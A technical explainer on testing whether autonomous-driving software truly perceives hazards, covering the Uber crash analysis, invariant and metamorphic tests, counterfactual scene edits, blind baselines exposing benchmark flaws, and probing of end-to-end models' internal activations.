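The software detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and tracked her until the crash, so it would have passed a check that tested only whether it detected an object in time. But each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

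The software then had to rely on an object's class to predict its path. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane and assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software didn't consider an "other" object a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It could have predicted from the woman's speed that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the failure involved both perception and prediction.

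The software planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards. That was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. The software then held back braking for one second, as it was designed to do to prevent unnecessary hard braking, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

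A rule against changing class after the first second would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, three seconds before the software detected the emergency, provided that the rule treated her as one object from the first detection. However, the software treated her as a new object after each change of class. A monitor that relied on the software's object identities could have missed the violation, just as the strict rule missed the gap in the 30-frame log. The monitor would have had to link the reports by position instead.

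If she had set out two seconds earlier, at an ordinary walking pace, she would have been nearly 3 metres farther across and probably out of the car's path. The software could have produced the same sequence of wrong classes and paths, and the car would have driven past at over 40 mph without hitting anyone. It would have passed a test that counted collisions. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the standard automatic braking that Uber had switched off avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave her a little more time to get past.

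Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks. Some of those encounters may have involved the same unstable labels. Operators could use a tablet to flag unusual behaviour by the car, but the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, not the label of each object, so they had no way to notice a wrong label unless it changed how the car drove.

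After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The company reported that, in a simulation using the recorded sensor data, a later version correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much difference the stored positions made.

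### When the code is closed

An outside tester may have neither the source code nor a readable list of objects. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of faults in how a program runs. They first ran a robot's software on normal inputs and recorded a low-level profile of each run, such as the number of instructions and memory operations. An algorithm then grouped similar profiles into clusters. For a new run p, they calculated

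score(p) = min over clusters C of [distance from p to the centre of C / average distance within C],

and treated any score above 1 as an anomaly. If the runs in the nearest cluster lie 4 units from its centre on average and the new run lies 10 units away, its score is 2.5. Dividing by the average distance allows more variation in modes of operation that normally vary a lot.

They tested this in simulation on a research robot and on Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, by putting extreme values into the messages that the robots' software received. On the research robot, their best profiling tool detected all safety violations and raised no false alarms. On Fetch, it detected 50% of violations, and a quarter of its alarms were false. Checking only for software crashes would have found 44% of the violations on the research robot and 6% on Fetch. Some apparent false alarms from another tool were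 real memory faults, caused by bad values in a map that the robot used for perception.

The method is less promising for accidental passes. The profiles contained no data values, so even a violated speed limit could go unnoticed if the program ran normally. A missed pedestrian may also go unnoticed, because software that misses the only pedestrian on a road will run much as it does on an empty road.

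Testers who can record the messages between components can check invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a run. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report finding 27 bugs in an unmanned ground vehicle, 22 of them only through such checks. The vehicle had a written safety specification, which most of the systems they tested lacked. If no limit is set on the time between messages, they suggest raising an alarm when the gap reaches, for example, three times its normal maximum. This would catch a planner using an old list of objects from the perception system.

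Even simple invariants need careful wording. Zizyte and colleagues found that on ArduPilot, a drone platform, a drone's speed in each direction could stay within the limit while its total speed exceeded it. For example, a drone moving at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east is travelling at about 5.7 m/s, which exceeds a 5 m/s limit. A rule against impossible pedestrian speeds also has to check the total speed.

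### Steady errors

If the software labels a pedestrian as a post in all 30 frames, it breaks none of the consistency rules, because the object is always there, keeps its class and moves smoothly. A pedestrian the software never detects has no entry in the record to check. Altering the image may not expose these errors either, since a detector that misses the pedestrian in every version is still consistent. These errors are also the most likely to recur, because they come from something the model has failed to learn and not from noise in a single frame.

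Tracking can hide detection errors by smoothing over them. If a pedestrian stops while the detector has lost them, the tracker may keep projecting them along their old path for several frames. The record then shows smooth, plausible motion in the wrong place. Running the rules on the raw detections as well as on the planner's input helps expose such errors.

Comparing sensors catches some steady errors, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose the camera and lidar software each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases. If half of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as a posture that was rare in the training data of both, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 200 cases.

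The tester therefore still needs some ground truth for stretches of driving that raised no alarm. People can label a random sample of frames from these stretches. If they check 300 frames, each from a separate scene with a pedestrian, and find no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the software is wrong in fewer than about 1% of such frames. This assumes that the labellers can find the pedestrians that the software missed.

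## Changing the scene to see whether the action follows

Even if labelled frames show that the software reported a pedestrian correctly, the car may have slowed for something else. A counterfactual test can help settle this. The tester must remove the pedestrian to see whether the car still slows, and must also check that an irrelevant change doesn't affect the car's behaviour.

### Setting up the comparison

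The test needs a scene in which a car that ignored the pedestrian would fail. Many test scenes don't meet this condition. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a car that merges onto a main road at the same constant speed as another vehicle. If the two collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point, they can't collide when their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. Suppose the car starts 50 metres from the merge point and the tester places the other vehicle at random between 0 and 100 metres from it. A car that ignored traffic would pass 80% of the tests.

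With a suitable scene, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose one object that should affect the car, such as a pedestrian in its path, and write down how the action should change without it.
2. Make one copy of the scene without that object, and a control copy with a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as the removal of a litter bin.
3. Run the system on all three versions with the same software, the same starting state and the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices).
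4. Compare the paths and speeds, then repeat the runs with other seeds.

The table shows how to read the results for a car that slows in the original scene.

| Pedestrian removed | Litter bin removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't slow | Slows | The car slowed for the pedestrian |
| Slows | Slows | Something else was enough to make the car slow |
| Slows | Doesn't slow | The car slowed for the litter bin |
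| Doesn't slow | Doesn't slow | The car reacts to the editing itself, or slows only when both objects are there |

Using the same seed removes much of the randomness, but not all of it. If the edited scene leads the software to make one extra random choice, all its later choices may differ too, so the tester needs several seeds. Suppose the car drives faster without the pedestrian in at least 15 of 20 pairs of runs. If removing the pedestrian made no difference, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

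The starting state is easy to get wrong because a car's behaviour can depend on what it did a few seconds earlier. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test began at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. In the CARLA simulator, the built-in autopilot crossed an intersection safely ahead of another vehicle, but when the researchers restarted the test from a state the car had passed through during that run, it accelerated more gently and collided. If a tester edits a recorded run partway through and restarts it there, the car's behaviour may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

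The tester should also record the direction of any change in behavior. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a drop in a driving score doesn't show whether a system became more or less cautious. A reference helps the tester judge the size of a change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes objects that a model names in its written reasoning and compares each response with the model's response to blank camera images.

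These edits are easiest in a simulator. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes the objects in a CARLA scene one at a time and reruns PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects as input. Deleting an entry from the list leaves no visual traces, but it tests only how the planner uses the list, not whether a perception system would have supplied the right one.

### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs, works even when nobody knows the correct output for either. In early 2018, software-testing researchers applied it to the part of Apollo that finds obstacles in lidar data. Apollo first discards all lidar points outside the drivable area, which it takes from a map, so a few extra points out there should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles detected in the original data and O′ is the set detected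 after the points are added, then

O ⊆ O′.

The researchers drew 1,000 frames at random from Baidu's published recordings, scattered random points outside the drivable area, ran the software on the original and altered frames, and counted the obstacles it detected. They did this with three different numbers of points.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
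| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points increased the data by less than 1%. In one frame, adding 10 points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. Baidu's perception team confirmed the error and suggested adding altered examples to the training data.

Counting obstacles is a rough check. It misses any frame in which a phantom replaced a real obstacle, so the true number of violations may be higher. But the researchers had no ground truth, so some of the obstacles that disappeared may have been phantoms. They also tested detection without the tracking stage, which can bridge a gap of one frame. Their results show that Apollo's lidar detection was fragile in 2018, but not how often a car would have acted wrongly because of it.

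Testers can check driving decisions in the same way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested LMDrive, an end-to-end driving model built around a language model, and found that it merged ahead of a vehicle approaching 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for the traffic to pass. The second vehicle shouldn't have mattered, because a car with enough time to merge ahead of the nearer vehicle also has enough time to merge ahead of the farther one. They also report that an autopilot can pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, without changing any distance or speed.

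### Easier versions of a passed test

A system that passes a test for the right reason should also pass easier versions of it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues checked this in simulation on eight autopilots. Four had separate stages: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. The other four were the end-to-end models InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

In each test, the car had to merge, change lanes or cross an intersection, and could either go ahead of an approaching vehicle or wait. A stationary vehicle blocked its route farther on. Moving either vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before remains safe and new ones become possible.

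Five of the eight autopilots passed a difficult version and then did worse in an easier one. All four end-to-end models had safety failures of this kind, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenarios. Apollo was the only staged system that had them, in 3.9% of lane changes. It also held back unnecessarily in 12.7% of merges. These reversals were much rarer than misjudgements of whether there was time to go, which Transfuser made in 71.5% of tests at intersections with yield signs.

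If a car merges safely into a narrow gap but collides in a wider one, it may not have judged the narrow gap correctly either. The tests don't show whether perception misplaced the approaching vehicle in the second run, or located it correctly and the planner chose a different manoeuvre anyway. The perception record of the failed run would help to separate these explanations. A team can't test only the hardest cases and assume that the system would pass the rest.

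### Editing objects out of camera images

A camera recording has no list of objects to delete, so the tester has to edit the images. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, call their version of this Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They started with 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They then used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background, producing about 3,000 edited images.

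They then ran Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on the original and edited images. A model of this type takes in images and text and produces a driving path, often with written reasoning. Alpamayo 1 generates several random paths for each image, so the researchers averaged them and measured how far the average moved:

shift = (1/T) Σ_t |p̄_t(edited) − p̄_t(original)|.

Here p̄_t is the average planned position at time step t, and T is the number of steps. The table gives the mean shift for some object classes.

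| Object removed | Number of objects | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m |

Some results are what a driver would expect. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres, although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 lights. Other results are odd. In one scene, a tennis racket had more influence than anything else. A pedestrian who had already crossed the road also ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

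A single odd ranking proves little, however. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, and only about 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. Among the three most influential objects in a scene, about 40% stayed in the top three. A tester who used one seed could easily attribute the system's action to the wrong object.

The class averages are less noisy, but they depend partly on the size of the edit. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, nearly three times as many as the second most influential. Removing a bus may move the path because the bus is gone or because a large part of the image has changed. To distinguish these causes, a tester could replace an equally large patch of wall or trees with newly generated wall or trees and measure how far the path moves. The model was also tested under unusual conditions, with a single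 still image as input and its other cameras blank.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* uses more controls. It edits pedestrians out of real images, verifies each edit with a detector, and gives the same edited images to six released driving models. It also changes the lighting, which shouldn't affect the plan. If a model's plan changes as much with the lighting as with the removal of a pedestrian, the change after the removal is weak evidence that the model was responding to the pedestrian.

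### Taking away the camera

Removing the entire image shows whether a test requires perception at all, though it can't show which object mattered. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network, AD-MLP, without camera or lidar data. Its inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and recent path, plus a command to turn or go straight.

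In the open-loop test that was standard at the time, AD-MLP's planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. VAD, which used cameras as well as ego state, was off by 0.37 metres. AD-MLP's paths led to slightly more collisions, 0.19% compared with 0.14%, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy and concluded that the test was inadequate.

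The inputs already contained much of the answer. Following common practice, the researchers set the command to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver moved more than 2 metres to that side in the next three seconds. The dataset also made the task easier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

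Li, Yu and colleagues also gave blank images to VAD itself. Its object detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. UniAD had the same 0.46-metre error with working cameras and ego state. When they told VAD that the car was moving at half its real speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The blank images are the stronger evidence of a fault, because the model lost all information about its surroundings and its plans became only slightly less accurate. The speed result alone doesn't show a fault, since any planner should plan a shorter path for a slower car.

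The images did have some effect that did not show up in the usual scores. With blank images, the share of planned paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%.

In a recording, the car's speed reflects what a human driver saw, so braking is a clue that there is something to brake for. This shortcut largely fails in closed loop, where the speed reflects only the system's own earlier decisions. On the closed-loop benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP succeeded in only 1% of runs.

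Language models can also answer questions about driving scenes correctly without seeing them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a set of questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 models that accept both images and text, then repeated the questions with black images. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with the real images and 59.5% with the black ones. Random guessing would have given about 33%.

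The questions themselves named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and a model could guess from these clues how the object was moving. In the original dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the clues in the wording remained.

Some models did need the images. Without them, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 17.5%, and the larger Qwen2-VL model's fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. All these models are now old, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the check is easy to repeat. Xie and colleagues also mentioned the image's defect in the question, for instance that a camera had failed. Several models then became less accurate, and some answered that they couldn't tell. They could evidently recognise an unusable image to some extent, but their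 answers seldom mentioned the defect unless the question did.

### Benchmark scores without sight of the traffic

In NAVSIM, a newer and widely used benchmark, a model receives one recorded moment and produces a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark then simulates the path and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) audited the scoring software of NAVSIM version 2.2 with two programs designed to ignore all other road users. One drives straight ahead, and the other follows the route on a map. If the score measures how well a system responds to traffic, both should rank below drivers who can see it.

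| Driver | Score with the affected software | Score with a diagnostic correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight, ignores traffic | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, ignores traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The scoring software recalculates the car's speed along each path before simulating it. On the setup that Wei and colleagues audited, this step could produce absurd speeds. In a set of 32 scenes, the straight-driving program's planned paths typically ended about 20 metres ahead, but the simulated ones ended about 5 kilometres away. The same error affected the human driver's path. Because NAVSIM cancels a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation, it cancelled nearly every penalty for leaving the road or the lane.

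The rule exists because a human driver sometimes has to cross a line to get round an obstacle. When the researchers fixed the calculation and kept the rule, the human driver again ranked above the straight-driving program, by 62.8 to 43.9 in one test of 450 scenes. When they kept the faulty calculation and switched off the rule, nearly everything scored zero.

The error depended on the versions of the numerical libraries installed alongside NAVSIM. Published results rarely list all these versions, so nobody knows how many results are affected, and the audit does not show whether the error affected the official leaderboard. Wei and colleagues recommend that teams report the library versions, blind programs' scores, how often the rule turns a failure into a pass, and whether the simulated paths stay close to the planned ones.

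Even when the scoring works, a model can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took DrivoR, a leading end-to-end model, and replaced its camera input with stored data from earlier drives at the same location. The stored data could show the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not the current traffic. After some retraining, the model scored 91.1 on NAVSIM version 1, compared with 93.7 when it used cameras. A network with only ego state scored 66.4. The human driver scored 94.8 in this test, so the error that Wei and colleagues found probably doesn't explain the model's high score without cameras.

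Löwens and colleagues found that the model without cameras drove more slowly, especially where heavy traffic was likely. A slow car has few chances to hit anything in four seconds. The ego state also helped the model. When it stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the human driver had usually begun to brake before the recorded moment, so the model only had to continue braking.

*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the main test set of NAVSIM version 1 as largely saturated and relies on a harder one from version 2, which includes artificial camera views from shifted positions. The harder set may not solve this problem, because Löwens and colleagues found that their model also came close to the camera-based one there. Its scores fell much further on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two closed-loop benchmarks with more demanding scenarios.

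*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which planners receive the true state of the scene. The best two planners scored 87.9 and 87.5 on NAVSIM, while the best end-to-end model in the comparison scored 84.0. But DrivoR, which uses only cameras, scores higher than either planner, so differences in planning can outweigh the advantage of a perfect view of the scene. As of late 2026, a high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a model perceived the traffic around it. A good score on a demanding closed-loop benchmark is better evidence, particularly if the team also publishes the score of a version without cameras.

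### How an edit can mislead

An edit can leave traces of the object it removes. If the tester removes a pedestrian but leaves the shadow, a car that still slows may be responding to the shadow. A pedestrian detector run on the edited image may not flag the shadow. An edit can also introduce something new. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland tested a simulated drone by rotating all the objects around it, which shouldn't have affected its landing. In some orientations the drone had trouble landing because the researchers hadn't rotated the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad. The test had found a real weakness in the drone's vision system, but it was a sensitivity to the shadow rather than to rotation.

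Changes in a network's internal activations are harder to judge. Panda and colleagues compared the vision network's activations for the original and edited images, and interpreted small negative differences as a sign that the edited areas were more uniform than the originals. But they calculated the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, so only rounding could make the result negative. The values were around 0.0000001 in size, so they are more likely to be numerical noise than evidence of editing.

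Other inputs may still reveal an object that has been removed from the image. If the recording starts after the car has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the ego state (the data on the car's own motion) will show the braking even when the pedestrian is gone from the image. The vehicle ahead may have its brake lights on for the same pedestrian, and the lidar data may still contain the pedestrian's outline. The tester should therefore start the edit before anyone reacts to the pedestrian and apply it to every sensor's data. In a simulator, the other road users can react to the changed scene.

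Changing one thing at a time can also mislead the tester when two causes are each enough to make the car stop. Suppose a car stops at a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian. It still stops if the tester removes only the pedestrian, and it still stops if the tester only turns the light green. After either test alone, the tester might conclude that the car ignored the change. The car drives on only when the tester makes both changes, which shows that either cause was enough. If the car had driven on at the green light with the pedestrian still there, the test would have shown that the car passed the original scene by accident, because it stopped for the red light and not for the pedestrian.

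Panda and colleagues describe a scene with three such causes: a person on the crosswalk and two red lights. Testing every combination takes eight versions of the scene. A tester who mainly wants to know whether each cause is enough by itself can remove all three and then put each one back alone, which takes five versions including the original.

Finally, a test can vary the wrong thing. The graded tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues change distances and speeds but not what the vehicles look like. A system that recognises only the vehicle models in its simulator could pass every test and still miss an unfamiliar truck on the road. Koopman, Kane and Black pointed out this weakness in classifiers that have overfitted to the appearance of objects.

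To cover both, a tester could combine five gap sizes with four vehicles that look different but are the same size, giving 20 scenes. If the car merges safely ahead of three of the vehicles but hits the fourth at the same gap, across several seeds, the fault is probably in perception. A planner that received the same class, position and speed for all four vehicles should have treated them the same way.

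## Reading the internal state of end-to-end models

A tester needs a list of objects to check that a planner received the same class, position and speed for all four vehicles, but an end-to-end model may not have one. If such a model has detected a vehicle, that information must be somewhere in its activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers look for it with probes, change the activations to see whether the model uses it, or split the activations into concepts people can name.

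### Training a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one fact from one layer of a network. A tester could use one to find out whether a model registers pedestrians in the car's path.

1. Run the model on several thousand recorded scenes and save one layer's activations for each.
2. Use ground truth to label each scene "pedestrian in path" or "no pedestrian in path".
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the driving model unchanged.
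4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on scenes from other drives.
5. Train the same kind of classifier on the model's raw input and compare the two.

The classifier calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where each h is an activation, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. A score above zero means "pedestrian in path". The classifier is simple on purpose, because a larger network trained on the same activations might learn to detect pedestrians by itself.

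The fifth step matters because, as *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out, a probe may be reading information already in the input. If the input includes the ego state, for instance, the human driver's braking alone might predict the label in 80% of recorded scenes. A probe that reaches 82% accuracy on the activations would then give little evidence that the model processed the image of the pedestrian.

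Another check is to train the probe on random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes assigning arbitrary labels to words to test whether a probe is merely memorising them. A driving team could assign a random label to each street in its recordings. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be recognising streets where pedestrians are common.

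Even a probe that passes both checks may be detecting something that often appears with pedestrians, such as a crosswalk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information, which may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Information that the model doesn't use

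Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested the difference between containing information and using it. They trained an image network to count black shapes in simple pictures. It has a set of activations for each patch of the image and a summary set from which it produces the answer.

One study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, it ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. It then copied the remaining shape's activations from the first run into the same layer of the second run and let the network finish. If the network's answer changed from one to two, the copied activations had affected it.

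In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the shapes' patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, copying the activations from the same patches did change the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly. Probes could also read the count from the summary activations well before those activations affected the output. The pictures were far simpler than a street, but the result doesn't depend on the task being counting, so a driving model could well have the same mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the output.

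The table applies this to a car with a pedestrian in its path.

| Probe reads the pedestrian? | Changing those activations moves the path? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model registers the pedestrian and uses the information |
| Yes | No | The model doesn't use the information, or the probe's weights are a poor guide to what to change |
| No | Yes | The model uses information that the probe can't read |
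| No | No | The model missed the pedestrian, or the tester chose the wrong layer |

The second row is ambiguous because many researchers change activations in the direction of the probe's own weights, and those weights can be misleading. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for probes that predict a number. If the activations vary along several uncorrelated directions, the probe gives each direction the weight

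w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between that direction and the target, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With no regularisation, a tiny variance can produce a huge weight.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without regularisation, the probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so it points almost entirely in the second direction. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

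Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B, then swapped the values along each probe's direction between pairs of people. With the unregularised probe, the model's answers were as far from the new target as with no intervention, a squared error of 13.7. With a regularised probe, the error fell to 7.1, although this probe fitted the birth years less closely. A tester who intervenes on an end-to-end model using an unregularised probe and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the model ignored a pedestrian. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the regularisation that makes interventions work best.

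As another safeguard, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks internal features both by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed the output far more often than removing features that ranked high only by probe weight.

Patching can also show which layers to examine. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studied three vision-language-action models for robot arms, in which a language-and-image network feeds a separate network that produces movements. The researchers took activations from a run in which the robot was to reach for one object, such as a banana, and put them into a run in which it was to reach for another, such as an apple. They then measured how far the planned movement shifted:

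E = (patched − original) · (reference − original) / |reference − original|².

The reference is the movement the model plans when asked for the other object. If patching moves the whole planned path halfway from the apple's path to the banana's, E is 0.5.

The movement network in the MolmoBot model reads from 36 layers, but patching what it read from layer 24 alone produced an E above 0.5. A version trained to read only layers 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated tasks, compared with 46.9% for the original. Layers like these are a sensible place for a probe because they are the nearest equivalent to a planner's input in a staged system. A fact that a probe can read only from a later layer may never reach the movement network. This evidence comes from robot arms, so a driving team would have to repeat the search on its own model.

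### Late recognition of a dangerous vehicle

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies probes and interventions to three models. One imitates recorded human drivers, one learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. All three receive the positions and movements of vehicles instead of camera images, so the study examines what the models infer about those vehicles, not whether they can detect them.

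The researchers used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of traffic. For the first two models, they excluded scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator couldn't handle, leaving about 90,000 scenes. They trained the imitation model on up to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning model on up to 10,000. In closed-loop tests on new scenes, the reinforcement-learning model reached its goal in 98.9% of cases and hit another vehicle in 2.3%. The imitation model's rates were 58.7% and 7.3%.

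For the probes, they divided a square of 100 by 100 metres around the car into an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell was 12.5 metres wide. Each probe had to name the cell in which a given vehicle would be one, two, three or four seconds later. They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's answers for a cell that are right) with recall R (the share of vehicles in that cell that it catches):

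F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They averaged F1 over the cells, so rarely occupied cells counted as much as common ones.

The probes scored over 50% for the imitation model's own car but under 10% for surrounding vehicles. After the imitation model was trained on 10,000 scenes, probes on its activations scored 7.0 percentage points higher than probes on the raw input for positions one second ahead, but only 1.9 points higher for positions four seconds ahead. For the reinforcement-learning model, probes on the activations scored 5.6 points higher than probes on the raw input at one second and 0.8 points lower at four. With more training data, the models' activations represented vehicles that would be close to the car a second later better than other vehicles, but they didn't clearly separate approaching vehicles from receding ones.

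These scores may understate what the models predict, because a linear probe can miss information. Each grid cell is also more than three lanes wide, so a vehicle can cut in from the next lane without changing cells.

Jeon and colleagues then examined runs that ended in a collision. For each cell, they took the probe's probability that a vehicle was there and compared its value shortly before the collision with its average over whole episodes. If a model's internal state had reflected the danger early, the probability should have risen near the car well before impact. In the imitation model, the rise was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but it had so few collisions that the researchers had to leave out many cells.

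One second is too little time for most cars to stop. The car in the earlier braking example needs 15 metres and would cover nearly 10 of them in that second. The analysis covers only collisions, so to find accidental passes, a tester would have to run it on close encounters that ended safely. If the signal rose just as late in those, the other driver or the layout of the road probably prevented the crash.

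The researchers also removed surrounding vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When they removed all the other vehicles, both driving models left the road more often and made less progress, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. The effect shrank with more training data. Jeon and colleagues attribute it to a dataset in which a car is rarely alone, and conclude that the models rely partly on the mere presence of traffic. In one scene, the lone car crashed after about four seconds, and the model's activations no longer contained a plan towards the goal. With traffic present, the car also crashed, but the activations still contained the plan and the car got back on course.

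### Correcting the model's prediction

To find out whether predictions about other vehicles affect the car's own plan, Jeon and colleagues changed the activations for one vehicle in an early layer:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ_s w_s.

Here g is the list of 128 activations for that vehicle, w_s is the list of probe weights for a chosen grid cell at future time s, |S| is the number of future times and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit makes the activations look as though the vehicle will be in the chosen cell. A second probe, on a later layer, then reads where the model plans to take its own car.

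In some scenes, the researchers placed the other vehicle's predicted position in the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan improved.

| Model | Plan adapted to an added conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
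| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan responded as intended in about three cases in five. The imitation model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for a new route, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed. The grid may explain some of these failures. Over four seconds, a car has to go about 3 m/s faster to be sure of reaching a different cell, so the probe could miss a smaller increase. The direction of the edit may also be a cause, given what Emneby and colleagues found about probe weights.

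The corrections improved 20 of 34 plans, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The researchers compared some corrections with edits towards a random cell, which left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but they show only a few such examples. They also measured success by the second probe's reading, not by the path the car drove. A change in activations can alter that reading without altering the steering. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information about other vehicles flows into the part of the network that contains the plan, but weaker evidence that correcting a prediction would prevent a crash.

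### Splitting activations into concepts

With a probe, the tester has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of recurring patterns from the activations without labels. It rebuilds each list of activations x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is a learned pattern and most of the strengths z are zero. Researchers then try to work out what each pattern stands for.

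In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this to two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They took the activations just before the scoring step. For GTRS they chose 256 patterns, of which at most 64 could be active at once. To name the patterns, they collected the scenes in which each was strongest, grouped patterns that were active together, and traced each one back to the parts of the camera image that affected it. One group, for instance, was active when a car was directly ahead.

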